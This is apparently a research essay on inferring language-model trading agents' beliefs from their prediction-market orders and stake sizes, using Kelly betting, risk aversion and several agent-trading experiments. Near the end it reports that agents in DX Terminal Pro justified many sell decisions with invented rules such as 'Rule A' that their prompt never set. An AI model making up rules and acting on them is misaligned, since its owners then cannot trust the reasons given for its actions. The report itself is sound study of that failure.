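A failed order is as good evidence of an agent's opinion as a filled one. In the Raven-Agent archive, 44 decisions reached an executable plan, but Wang and colleagues could match only 18 fills. A small OpenAI model had a fill rate of 84.4% in Arora and Malpani's simulator. The exchange often rejected orders from Prediction Arena's agents, which could not leave an order waiting at a chosen price. In the rate-cut example, an analyst who overlooked a rejected order for YES would put the agent's credence below 0.54, although the attempt shows that it was above 0.54.

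Misreading the settlement rule can reverse the bound. Robinhood's *How event contracts work* gives the example of a contract on the question "Will there be NO change in price?" Buying NO is then a bet that the price will change, and an agent that gets this backwards buys the side it thinks less likely. Less obvious mistakes change which proposition the agent is betting on in its own mind. The crude oil contract settled on the CME exchange's official daily settlement price, not on the highest price during the day. Raven-Agent's notes show that it checked this and lowered its probability for YES by 20 points as a result. If an agent took "hit $100" to include a brief spike, its trade would have reflected its credence in a more likely event.

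An agent may also pass up a good contract because it has a better use for the cash. Raven-Agent ranks contracts by

(p/q − 1) × 30/T,

where p is its probability that the contract pays, q is the price, and T is the number of days to settlement, counted as at least one. The result is roughly the expected return per month. Take a contract at 50 cents that the agent thinks 60% likely to pay in 180 days. Its expected return is 20%, but its score is only 0.03. Another contract at 50 cents has a 53% chance of paying in three days. Its expected return is 6% and its score is 0.6, so the agent prefers it despite the smaller edge. Because the software keeps at most four contracts in a round, the first may go unbought even though the agent thinks it underpriced by 10 cents.

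The formulas can allow for this. If the agent expects to earn a return r elsewhere before the contract settles, it will buy YES only if

p ≥ (a + c)(1 + r).

With r at 10%, the cut-offs in the rate-cut example move from 0.54 to 0.594 for YES and from 0.47 to 0.417 for NO. An analyst rarely knows r, but buying YES shows a credence of at least 0.54 whatever r is. A decision to buy neither could reflect any credence from 0.417 to 0.594 if r is 10%.

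Most missing trades are even weaker evidence of credence, because the agent never considered the contract. On the day of the crude oil order, Raven-Agent's software fetched 1,544 markets, filtered them down to 92, and selected 12 for closer analysis. The lack of trades in the other 1,532 is no evidence of the model's credences. Prediction Arena's agents saw the same list of contracts on Kalshi but had to search for contracts on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues report that in three days of paper trading, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket. It is more likely that something about the format kept the model from trading on Kalshi than that its credence was between the cut-offs for every contract. The latter would mean that it agreed closely with the market on everything from the weather to the Oscars.

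### Buying in order to resell

The bounds also assume that the agent holds to settlement. If it plans to sell earlier, its profit depends on the later price, and it pays a second fee when it sells. It buys YES only if

expected resale price ≥ a + 2c.

In the rate-cut example, an agent that buys YES to resell must expect to sell at 56 cents or more on average. Suppose its credence in a cut is 0.46, but it thinks a speech next week will probably lead other traders to bid up YES. It gives a 70% chance of selling at 65 cents and a 30% chance of selling at 45, for an average of 59 cents. After two fees, it expects to make 3 cents by buying YES and reselling. If it had to hold to settlement, it would buy NO instead, with an expected profit of 1 cent. A reader who assumes that the agent will hold YES to settlement will wrongly infer that its credence is at least 0.54 and favors YES at these prices.

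If the agent expects other traders to adopt its opinion before it sells, it expects a resale price close to its own credence, and its purchase does show a high credence in the event. But the order doesn't show whether the agent expects this.

This matters for Prediction Arena because its agents closed most of their positions early. GPT-5.2 held only 16.6% of its positions to settlement. The prompt told agents to decide, before researching a trade, whether to bet on the outcome or trade on price movements. An agent betting on the outcome was to calculate the true probability, while an agent trading on price movements was to set a target price and identify what would move the market. An agent's reasoning should therefore often show which kind of trade it intended.

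Whether a purchase is good evidence of an agent's credence depends on what the agent planned when it bought, not on whether it held the position to settlement. Holding depends partly on what happens after the purchase, so keeping only settled positions can skew the sample. GLM-4.7's largest gain at settlement was $18.24 and its largest loss was $367.80, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it sold winning positions quickly and sometimes held losing ones. If so, its settled positions contain too many of its mistakes. An agent may also buy intending to hold, then sell a day later because of fresh news, and the purchase is still good evidence of its credence on the day it bought.

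Software closes some positions without the model deciding to exit. Raven-Agent's software closes any position whose loss passes a fixed share of its cost, and Alpha Arena's closed Claude's bitcoin trade at its target.

### Closing a position by buying the other side

On Kalshi, buying NO while holding YES closes some or all of the YES position rather than opening a new bet against the event. Traders call this netting, and Interactive Brokers' *Executions and Netting* shows how it appears in a broker's records. In its example, an account holding 100 YES contracts buys 10 NO and is left with 90 YES. The trade history lists the purchase of 10 NO, a netting of 10 YES and a netting of 10 NO as separate trades, so someone counting trades would mistake one decision for three.

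If the same account then buys 130 NO contracts, the first 90 cancel its YES contracts and the other 40 open a position against the event. The analyst has to split the log entry at that point, which requires a running count of the contracts the agent owns.

The words "buy" and "sell" alone don't identify which outcome a trader is betting on either. According to Polymarket's documentation for its US exchange, a trader can sell YES without owning any, which opens a bet against the event. Kalshi's *Buying Yes vs Selling No* treats selling NO as equivalent to betting that the event will happen.

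The bound from a new order fails more easily when applied to a closing order. It holds for both if the agent cares only about expected profit and has no other use for its cash, because the agent then gives up a YES contract only if it gets at least p for it. But suppose an agent with a credence of 0.60 holds a YES contract and can earn 10% elsewhere before settlement, and the ask for NO falls to 42 cents. Buying NO completes a pair worth $1, so after the 2-cent fee the agent gets 56 cents now for a contract it values at 60. The 56 cents will grow to more than 61 by settlement, so the agent should sell. Reading the order as a new bet on NO would wrongly imply a credence of at most 0.56.

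Risk aversion can likewise keep an agent without a position from buying NO, but it can't make that agent buy NO if the agent thinks NO is overpriced. An agent that already has a lot of money in YES, however, may well sell YES for less than its credence to reduce the amount it could lose.

Netting can also link different contracts. Kalshi gives the example of markets on who will be confirmed as Secretary of State, where at most one candidate can win. A trader who buys NO on Hillary Clinton at 60 cents and NO on John Kerry at 70 cents has paid $1.30, but at least one contract must pay $1, so Kalshi returns that dollar immediately. If the trader bought the Clinton contract first, buying the Kerry contract raises its available cash by 30 cents, but it gives up $1 if Kerry is confirmed. An agent that needs cash might do this even if it put Kerry's chances slightly above 30%. An analyst who infers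 prices from changes in the cash balance would also get them badly wrong.

### Why a perpetual future gives no event probability

A perpetual future pays the change in a price, so an agent that goes long on bitcoin shows only that it expects the price to rise, on average, by more than its trading costs. Many different sets of probabilities give the same average. For example, the agent might think bitcoin has a 90% chance of falling $300 and a 10% chance of rising $5,000. The average is a gain of $230, so going long makes sense even though the agent thinks bitcoin will probably fall.

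A profit target and a stop-loss give the trade something closer to a yes-or-no outcome. Claude bought bitcoin at $108,026 with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. It stood to gain $2,974 per bitcoin at the target and lose $1,665 at the stop. If the position can close only at those two prices, and h is the probability of reaching the target first, the trade is worth making before costs only if

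h ≥ 1,665 / (2,974 + 1,665) ≈ 0.36.

If costs came to $100 per bitcoin, the threshold would be about 0.38. This is a weak bound, because a price with no average drift would reach the target first about 36% of the time. The order shows only that Claude thought the probability was at least slightly higher than that. A belief of 0.40 would justify the trade, as would one of 0.72, the confidence score Claude gave.

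Even this bound depends on assumptions that the log may show to be false. The model could close the position whenever the software prompted it, and its plan included a condition for abandoning the trade. In Nof1's test runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro often overrode its exit plan and closed early. In a sudden fall, the stop order may execute below the price the model chose. The order may also contain different levels from the ones the model meant. In Nof1's tests, a small Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and described its target as 0.5% higher, but the number it wrote was only about 0.3% higher.

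Event contracts can cover the same asset without these complications. The Kalshi data that Arora and Malpani replay include 23 contracts on bitcoin's price. If an agent buys YES on one such contract and NO on another with a higher threshold, the purchases put limits on its credence in two definite events.

### Which trades to keep

An analyst should count an order as evidence of the agent's credence if it opens or adds to a position in an event contract and the log shows either the price the agent saw or the most it would pay. In its written reasoning before the order, the agent should also have treated the order as a bet on the outcome and correctly stated when the contract pays. An order that meets these conditions counts even if it never filled or the agent later sold the position. If an order closes one position and opens another, only the part that opens the new position counts.

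The analyst should leave out orders that close a position, purchases for resale and exits triggered by software. If the agent's reasoning doesn't show what it planned, the analyst can report results with and without the order. It is best to sort the orders before checking how the contracts settled, so that the outcomes can't influence which orders are left out.

Decisions not to trade need a stricter test. They are evidence of the agent's probability only if it considered that contract at that price, had cash and room under its position limits, and declined because of the price. According to its notes from March 20, Raven-Agent passed over a contract on bitcoin falling to $55,000 because NO already cost 93.7 cents, which left little to gain. This is some evidence that it did not think the probability of NO was much above 93.7%. It passed over contracts on oil reaching $105 and $110 mainly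 because they overlapped with the $100 contract, so those decisions should be left out.

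## Reading a probability from the size of a trade

An agent that buys YES at 40 cents may have a credence of 0.41 or 0.95, and the price and side of the trade don't show which. The size of the purchase might help, because traders usually stake more when they are more confident. To turn that size into a probability, an analyst needs a rule for how much an agent with a given credence would stake. The standard rule comes from John Kelly, who showed in 1956 what fraction of a bankroll a gambler should bet each time for the bankroll to grow fastest over many bets.

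### The Kelly stake and how to invert it

Let p be the agent's credence in the event and q the price of a YES contract, with any fee included. The agent stakes a share f of its bankroll and plans to hold to settlement. If we count the bankroll as 1, the agent buys f/q contracts. Its wealth becomes 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. Under Kelly's rule, the agent picks the f that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth:

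p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

On a logarithmic scale, doubling the bankroll is as good as halving it is bad, and losing everything is infinitely bad. The expression peaks where its derivative with respect to f is zero, which gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

The Kelly fraction is the agent's edge (its credence minus the price) divided by the profit on a winning contract, so an agent with no edge stakes nothing. If a contract that pays $1 is priced at 40 cents, an agent with a credence of 0.55 stakes 0.15/0.60, or 25% of its bankroll.

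Solving for p turns a stake back into a credence:

p = q + f(1 − q).

If an agent stakes 6% of its bankroll at 40 cents, its implied probability is 0.40 + 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.436.

The agent's probability can also be calculated from the wealth it would have after a win. When a Kelly bettor wins, its wealth is multiplied by p/q. The agent above would go from 1 to 1.09, and multiplying 1.09 by the price of 0.40 again gives 0.436. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that Bayes' theorem has the same form. A hypothesis's credibility is multiplied by the probability it assigned to what happened, divided by the probability that all the hypotheses together assigned to it. If the market price is used as that overall probability, a Kelly bettor's bankroll rises and falls like the credibility of its forecasts.

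The analyst also has to decide what counts as the bankroll. Suppose an agent has a $10,000 account with $4,000 in cash and buys $600 of YES at 40 cents. The stake is 6% of the account, which implies a probability of 0.436, but 15% of the cash, which implies 0.49.

### Adding risk aversion

Kelly's rule fixes how much risk the agent accepts, and many agents will want less. Economists often describe such agents as having constant relative risk aversion, measured by a number g. An extra dollar is worth w^(−g) to an agent with wealth w. Doubling the agent's wealth therefore halves the value of an extra dollar when g is 1 and quarters it when g is 2. A Kelly bettor has a g of 1.

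The agent keeps buying until one more contract would add nothing to its expected utility. At that point

p(1 − q)(wealth if won)^(−g) = (1 − p)q(wealth if lost)^(−g).

Write logit x for ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. Rearranging gives

logit p = logit q + g ln(wealth if won / wealth if lost).

For the 6% stake at 40 cents, wealth is 1.09 after a win and 0.94 after a loss, so the last logarithm is 0.148. The logit of 0.40 is −0.405. With g at 1, the sum is −0.257 and p is 0.436, as before. With g at 2, p is 0.473, and with g at 4 it is 0.547. The same order could therefore come from an agent that puts the event's probability below one half or above it, depending on g.

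For small stakes the implied edge is close to g × f × (1 − q), so doubling the assumed risk aversion roughly doubles the edge. The exact form of the utility function matters much less. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives a demand formula for traders with a different kind of risk aversion. In that formula, the logit of p equals the logit of q plus the risk-aversion coefficient times the number of contracts per dollar of wealth. With a coefficient of 1, the 6% stake again implies a probability of 0.436.

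Many gamblers reduce their risk more simply, by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. An agent that bets a quarter of it, as Raven-Agent's software does, would stake 6% at a credence of 0.544, almost the same credence as with a g of 4. Gamblers usually do this because their estimate of p may be wrong, but an observer who sees only the stakes can't distinguish this doubt from a dislike of risk.

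### Separating belief from caution

One stake gives one equation with two unknowns, p and g. The 6% stake fits a credence of 0.436 if g is 1, and a credence of 0.70 if g is about 8.5. More trades don't solve the problem. If the analyst doubles g, every implied probability moves further from its price, and the new set fits all the stakes exactly as well as the old one.

The analyst can estimate g from a bet with known odds. Suppose the agent can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a ticket drawn from an urn wins, and 60 of the 100 tickets are winners. The agent's credence should be 0.60, and a Kelly bettor would stake 20%. If the agent stakes 5%, its g is about 4. Applying that g to the 6% stake on the rate cut gives a credence of about 0.55. This works only if the agent treats risk the same way when betting on tickets as when betting on interest rates.

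Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examined a way to keep risk aversion from distorting the measured probability in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988). The agent chooses between winning $100 if the bank cuts its rate and winning $100 if someone draws a winning ticket. The experimenter changes the number of winning tickets until the agent has no preference. If that happens at 55 tickets in 100, the agent's credence in a cut is 0.55. Both options offer the same two results, $100 or nothing, so the agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice.

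Kadane and Winkler also showed that the method fails when the agent already stands to gain or lose money on the event. An agent that holds a lot of YES will be richer if the bank cuts its rate, so the extra $100 is worth less to it in that case and it will choose the tickets too often. This is the same problem as in the example of the homeowner and the hurricane. A researcher can easily avoid it with a language model by asking for the choice in a fresh session with an empty account.

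Rerunning the model at other prices also separates its credence from its risk aversion, as long as the new prices don't change its opinion. Even a very cautious agent should buy a little of anything it thinks is underpriced, so the price at which it stops buying shows its credence whatever its g. If the agent stakes 6% at 40 cents and stops buying at 55 cents, its credence is about 0.55 and its g is about 4. Fees and minimum order sizes make the stopping point slightly less precise.

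An analyst who has only the log can estimate g by assuming that the agent is well calibrated and choosing the value that makes the implied probabilities match how often the events happened. The same trades can't then be used to test whether the agent is well calibrated.

### What a position limit hides

Prediction Arena's agents could not put more than 15% of their account into one market. At a price of 60 cents, a full-Kelly bettor reaches that limit with a credence of 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.66. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that the market prices at 60 cents and a model correctly thinks is 90% likely. A full-Kelly bettor with that credence would put 75% of the account into the market, but the limit would restrict an agent with $10,000 to buying $1,500 of YES. A full-Kelly bettor with the same account and a credence of 0.67 would also buy $1,500.

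The credence at which an agent reaches the limit depends on the price and on its risk aversion:

| Price of YES | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 40 cents | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 60 cents | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 80 cents | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A stake at the limit therefore gives only a lower bound on the credence, though a somewhat tighter one than the price and side of the purchase give. Zhang and colleagues grant that the limit may keep very confident models from betting as much as they should. They set the limit to stop an agent from losing everything on one bet, which would have ended its part in the experiment.

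The limit applied to the total the agent had paid for its position, so the analyst has to add up its purchases. An agent that already had 10% of its account in a market could add only 5%, and that last order, taken alone, would look cautious. Adding to a position may itself be evidence of belief. Zhang and colleagues report that some models won more than 80% of the positions they added to, while others won fewer than 40%. These win rates, like others, mean little without the prices the models paid.

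Stakes below the limit carry most of the information, but the Kelly reading of them can look implausible. A position that loses at settlement pays nothing, so the loss is roughly what the agent paid. GPT-5.2's largest such loss was $124.12, or between 1% and 2% of its account. On a full-Kelly reading, its credence was less than 2 percentage points above the price. Grok 4.20 once lost $927.64, around a tenth of its account, which at a price of 50 cents would imply a credence about 5 points above the price. The prompt told agents to size positions by conviction, timing, risk and available capital, so GPT-5.2 may have staked less because it was more careful, rather than because it agreed more closely with the market.

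### Whether models bet more when they are surer

All of these formulas assume that an agent's stakes depend systematically on its credences. Experiments with simulated money give mixed evidence for this assumption.

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max to predict whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predictors started with a million units of a fictional currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds.

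| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were clearly right more often, so the stakes ranked the predictions fairly well, but they would be useless as probabilities. At even odds, a full-Kelly bettor with a million units stakes 40,000 when its credence is 0.52, but predictions with stakes that large were almost always right. The models had reason to bet less than the Kelly formula gives for a single bet, because each round contained 150 bets and the stakes together could not exceed the bankroll. The average stake in the first round could therefore be at most 6,667.

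Part of the pattern may also come from changes over time. The predictors' bankrolls grew nearly sevenfold on average, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. The models could therefore afford larger stakes in the later rounds, when they were also more accurate. Sorting the bets by share of bankroll within each round would remove this effect. In one run, Qwen staked a single unit on every prediction in the first round, so those 150 stakes don't show which predictions it trusted more.

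In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. They compared each stake with the model's stated confidence in its pick and with its claimed edge, which is the model's probability minus the market's.

Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence but only 0.13 with its edge, the gap between its probability and the market price. Ding and colleagues call this Kelly-like, which seems generous. A Kelly bettor stakes more on a favourite than on an outsider when the edge is the same, but it stakes nothing on an outcome it considers 80% likely if the price is 80 cents. Grok mostly bet more on likelier winners, whether or not they were underpriced. An analyst who used the Kelly formula to infer Grok's probabilities from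 its stakes would report large disagreements with the market that don't appear in Grok's own probabilities. The correlation with edge could also be low because all four models' probabilities stayed very close to the market's, which made the edges small, and because the measured edges may have differed from those Grok saw when it looked up the odds.

Claude's stakes fell slightly as its confidence rose (a correlation of −0.20), because it bet more on outsiders that it thought were underpriced. Gemini staked $84 on average, so the $100 limit hid much of any variation in its opinions.

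A model may intend to use Kelly's rule but fail to apply it. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) ran five models five times each through a simulated season of betting on English football and asked them to maximise the long-run growth of their bankroll. Kelly's rule is designed for that goal, so the inversion with g at 1 ought to work well. Nearly every model discussed the rule in its reasoning. However, in 9 of the 25 runs the model chose its stakes without a principled method, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly stake but never used it.

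Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to calculate a quarter of the Kelly stake but failed to call it, and ended one run by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. An analyst who applied the Kelly formula to that bet would mistakenly infer that the model was nearly certain of the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 used the rule more consistently, but in one run it cut its fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 of the Kelly stake after a series of losses. At a price of 40 cents, a credence of 0.544 calls for a 6% stake before that change and a 3.6% stake after it. An analyst who missed the change would infer a credence of 0.486 from the smaller stake.

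The instructions in this experiment also made the models' bets differ from their beliefs. Grady and colleagues told the models to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban them if they didn't, because the season had already taken place and a model might remember the results. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but still followed its statistical program's recommendation. A Kelly bettor that sure of a result would have staked almost its entire bankroll. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that the edge its program had found on a Burnley match was implausible, but bet on it anyway. Those stakes reflect the programs' probabilities, even though the models wrote the programs.

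### Claude's bitcoin trade

Claude's bitcoin order in Alpha Arena includes everything needed to infer a probability from its size except a clear event. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026. It stood to gain $1,844 if the price reached its target of $111,000, or to lose $1,032, about 10% of its account, if the price fell to its stop of $106,361.

Suppose the trade must end at one of those two prices, and let h be Claude's credence that bitcoin reaches the target first. The break-even value, 0.36, takes the place of the price q. Claude's wealth would be 1.180 times its current level at the target and 0.899 times at the stop. The formula with g at 1 then gives

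logit h = logit 0.359 + ln(1.180 / 0.899),

and h is 0.42. With g at 2 it is 0.49, and with g at 4 it is 0.62. To get to 0.72, the confidence score that Claude gave, g has to be about 5.6.

The calculation can also run from a probability to a trade size. If Claude had thought the target 72% likely and bet the full Kelly amount, it would have risked 56% of the account and held about 3.5 bitcoin, worth 37 times the account. The contest's leverage limit ruled that out, but with all its free cash at 20 times leverage, Claude could have held about 1.5 bitcoin, the full-Kelly bet for a credence of 0.52. Its order was much smaller because it used the maximum leverage on only part of its cash, so the limit doesn't explain the small position.

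Claude's written reasoning, which Nof1 published with the order, suggests a simpler origin for the size. In it, Claude considered using 40% of its available cash, or $3,323, at 20 times leverage, which comes to about 0.62 bitcoin at the price in its prompt. Claude mentioned a risk of about $997 but never worked out a probability. A round percentage of cash may still reflect how sure Claude was, but the difference between 0.42 and, say, 0.45 probably doesn't mean anything.

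Claude also owned $12,387 of another cryptocurrency, XRP, when it bought the bitcoin. Cryptocurrencies often rise and fall together, so the gap between its wealth after a win and after a loss was wider than the bitcoin trade alone would make it. If XRP moves by the same percentage as bitcoin, the full-Kelly reading rises from 0.42 to about 0.44. This correction is small, but it would be much larger for an agent with ten related positions.

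### What the 0.72 could refer to

The score of 0.72 is hard to interpret as Claude's probability of reaching the target before the stop, though that is the most natural guess. Claude held its position and gave the same score just before the exit, when bitcoin was almost at the target. At that point, waiting for bitcoin to hit the target or the stop was worthwhile only if the chance of reaching the target first was at least 97%. If Claude had put that chance at 72%, it would have expected to lose more than $1,100 per bitcoin by holding and should have closed the trade.

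Claude may instead have meant its chance of making any profit at all, which would be a much weaker claim. A price with no tendency to rise or fall will go up by $650 before it goes down by $1,665 about 72% of the time. A trader who planned to close at the first small gain could therefore report a confidence of 0.72 without believing that bitcoin was underpriced. The score could also be a grade for the quality of the trade rather than the probability of any event.

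The same published record includes two other positions, in XRP and ether, that can be compared with the bitcoin trade. Their Kelly readings are approximate because they assume an account of about $10,000 for XRP and $11,000 for ether.

| Position | Break-even chance of reaching the target first | Full-Kelly reading | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Ether | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
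| XRP | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The scores are in the same order as the Kelly readings, though all the scores are far higher. With three positions, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The amounts at risk are in a different order. Claude reported more confidence in ether than in XRP but listed only $357.50 at risk on ether, compared with $594.70 on XRP.

Differences in position size between models are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-Max reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of those taken by GPT-5, which reported the lowest. Since the prompt tied position size to confidence, this may show only that both models followed the instruction.

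A researcher could test whether a model's score is the probability of the price reaching the target before the stop by raising the target on the order form from $111,000 to $115,000 and keeping the stop fixed. The higher target is less likely to be reached first, so the score may be this probability if it falls, but not if it stays at 0.72.

### When the stake changes and the side does not

An analyst who has measured an agent's risk aversion still has to assume that it stays the same from one trade to the next. Different reading material or a sentence in the prompt may be enough to change a language model's risk aversion.

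Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a simulated game in which models see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with the market news blacked out. They bet for or against US stocks and government bonds, with as much leverage as they like. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor. It then told them to read its own book on how much to invest and had them play again, so it had an interest in the result.

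| Model | Mean stock bet, before and after the book | Bets in the right direction, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.2× → 1.7× | 67.9% → 65.3% |
| ChatGPT | 6.1× → 1.1× | 62.6% → 61.5% |
| Gemini | 14.6× → 3.3× | 55.3% → 57.9% |
| Grok | 11.9× → 2.2× | 48.8% → 46.8% |

The bets shrank by a factor of three to six, while the models picked the right direction about as often as before. Each game has only 30 bets, so over ten games a change of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

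Elm Wealth judges bet sizes with the Merton share, a rule that generalises Kelly's to other levels of risk aversion. Under this rule, the volatility an investor accepts should equal the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) divided by risk aversion. Elm Wealth thinks a typical wealthy investor has a risk aversion between 2 and 4. If Claude expected the Sharpe ratio it achieved, its risk aversion was about 2.6 before the book and nearly 10 after it. Gemini's rose from 0.3 to 2.2. An analyst who still used 2.6 for Claude after the book would conclude that it had lost most of its confidence in its forecasts.

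In Elm Wealth's experiment, the book about the dangers of betting too much might well have made the models less confident that stocks would rise. The share of correct bets wouldn't reveal this, because it measures how often a model picked the right direction, not how sure it was. A model could lower its credence in a rise from 0.80 to 0.60 and still expect one. Elm Wealth didn't report the models' probabilities, so its results are consistent with a change in risk aversion but don't establish one. Asking the models for the probability of a rise before each bet, with and without the book, would help show whether their credences changed.

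The firm also asked the models how they would play a coin-flip game with known odds, and all four gave excellent answers based on Kelly's rule. In the newspaper game, the same models bet far too much before they had read the book. Elm Wealth concludes that they failed to connect the two problems. They may instead have overrated their ability to predict markets from headlines, in which case their risk aversion was the same in both games and their credences were too extreme. Until someone tests which explanation is right, risk aversion measured with coins or urns is an unreliable guide to a model's market bets.

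Individual bets could also vary widely between runs. The basic version of Claude played the same 15 front pages ten times. On one page, it bet exactly 8 times its wealth against stocks every time. On another, its bets ranged from 15 times its wealth against stocks to 12 times in favour. The stake from a single run may therefore be far from the model's typical bet.

Maresca varied agents' attitude to risk through the prompt. In his simulated market, ten copies of GPT-5.2 traded contracts on an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Each began with $10,000 and saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability. Half of the prompts described the agent as having a high tolerance for risk and half as having a medium one. Maresca also tried low-risk agents in pilot runs but dropped them because they rarely traded. They probably held back because of the risk tolerance described in their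 prompt, so their lack of trades is poor evidence that their credences were close to the market price.

Among the agents that stayed, those with high risk tolerance put more than 80% of their wealth into contracts when the event was four days away, and those with medium tolerance put in about 65%. Both groups had evidence of the same quality, so using one value of g to infer every agent's probability would mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in belief.

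The share of wealth the agents put into contracts also depended on what else they could do with their money. When settlement was two years away and leftover cash could earn a guaranteed 8% or a riskier expected 20%, the average share fell from 74.9% to 16.9%. It was 61.6% when the contracts themselves also paid 8% interest. The evidence about the event was no weaker over two years than over four days. A lower stake on a distant event may therefore reflect the return on other investments, which the Kelly formula leaves out.

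The agents had to state a probability with every set of orders, so Maresca's transcripts allow a direct check of the inversion. One medium-risk agent saw 12 successes in 200 draws and put the probability of the event at 0.064, so its probability for NO was 0.936. It offered to buy 3,000 NO contracts at 90 cents and 2,000 at 88. Filling both orders would cost $4,460 and leave the agent with about $10,540 if the event didn't happen and $5,540 if it did. If the last contract costs 90 cents, the full-Kelly reading for NO is 0.945, within one percentage point of the stated 0.936. This match is weaker support for the inversion than it seems, because anyone who buys NO at 90 cents for profit must have a credence between 0.90 and 1.

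At the end of trading, the account shown in the transcript instead held 56,257 YES contracts at 6 cents each, which made up 35% of its wealth. A Kelly bettor would hold that much only with a credence of about 0.39, but the evidence in this market pointed to a probability near 0.05. The agent may have hoped to resell, or it may have bet far more than its opinion justified. If its credence was still 0.064 and it was betting on the event, its risk aversion was about 0.03, although its prompt included an instruction to avoid excessive risk.

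## How the scaffold shapes the positions

Maresca's agents all had evidence of the same quality, but those whose prompts described a high tolerance for risk staked more. The prompt is part of an agent's scaffold, which is everything around the model that shapes its orders, including tools, memory, limits and the software that places trades. A scaffold can change what an agent buys as well as how much. An order may therefore reflect the opinion of the model, whoever wrote the prompt, or the account's owner, and some orders reflect nobody's opinion.

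### One order from market data to fill

Barton and colleagues published much of the prompt template used in DX Terminal Pro, so readers can follow an order through that system. Suppose a hypothetical agent has 1 ether to spend. Its owner has set the trade-size slider to 5, the highest level, and capped each trade at 30% of the available ether.

| Stage | What happens to the order | What decides it |
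|---|---|---|
| Market data | The prompt shows a coin that rose 12% in an hour | Software selects the figures and time spans |
| Owner's strategy | No written instruction applies, so the agent may trade at its own discretion | The owner |
| Rules in the prompt | The agent last bought this coin more than 20 minutes ago, so it may buy again | The developers |
| Memory | The prompt lists recent decisions, including that purchase | Software selects what to list |
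| Choice | The agent picks the coin and proposes to spend 0.30 ether | The model, guided by the slider and told about the cap |
| Checks | The order passes, because it is within the balance and the cap | Software, using the owner's cap |
| Execution | The trade goes through at a price within the permitted tolerance | The market and the owner's tolerance |

The model chose which coin to trade and when. The amount is weak evidence of its confidence, because agents with the slider at 5 usually spent about 95% of their ether, and here the cap limited the agent to 30%.

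An owner can also choose the coin for the agent. If a high-priority strategy says "buy now", the agent is supposed to carry it out as soon as it can, so the order reflects what the owner thinks. The template lets an agent label an order with the strategy it directly carries out. An analyst can use these labels to exclude such orders, but will miss some because labelling is optional.

The slider only adds text to the prompt, which the model may not follow, while software enforces the cap by rejecting any order above it.

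### What a change of wording can do

Before launch, Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks and measured the effects. When they moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph in version 2.8 to the first in version 2.9, the share of agents' written reasoning that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. They say that the model, the wording and the market did not change between the two versions.

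Version 2.9 also introduced minimum rates at which agents should hold back from trading, which may slightly confound the comparison. But those minimums seem unlikely to make agents cite fees 25 times as often.

The 3% and 74% describe only the agents' reasoning, and an agent can cite fees without trading differently. A measure closer to the decisions themselves is how often fees were the leading reason not to trade. In one test population, they were the leading reason for 32.5% of such decisions. After Barton and colleagues put the fee next to the coins' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%, the share fell below 10%. The earlier decisions were therefore poor evidence that the agents thought the coins fairly priced, because they mostly reflected the layout of the prompt.

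Agents also sold coins because of rules that did not exist. In 57% of sell decisions, their reasoning cited an invented rule, such as "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after Barton and colleagues removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, explained that earlier decisions were not precedents, and forbade agents to invent thresholds or named rules. Both figures come from samples of the reasoning labeled by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the new prompt forbade the invented rules that the labels counted, some agents may have kept selling for much the same reasons but described them differently.

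Agents tended to treat numbers in the prompt as targets. Some agents that read "allocate up to 33%" put a third of their money into each coin and then kept trading to hold the positions at that size. In an event market, a 33% stake at 40 cents would imply a credence of 0.60 if the agent were betting full Kelly. But these agents took the 33% from the prompt, so it isn't evidence of how likely they thought a gain was. The minimum rates for holding back had a similar effect. Agents on the most active setting traded in 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% for agents on the middle setting.

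An agent's memory could also prompt trades. Some agents treated the number of calls since their last trade as a reason to trade again, so Barton and colleagues filtered repeated decisions out of the history the agents saw.

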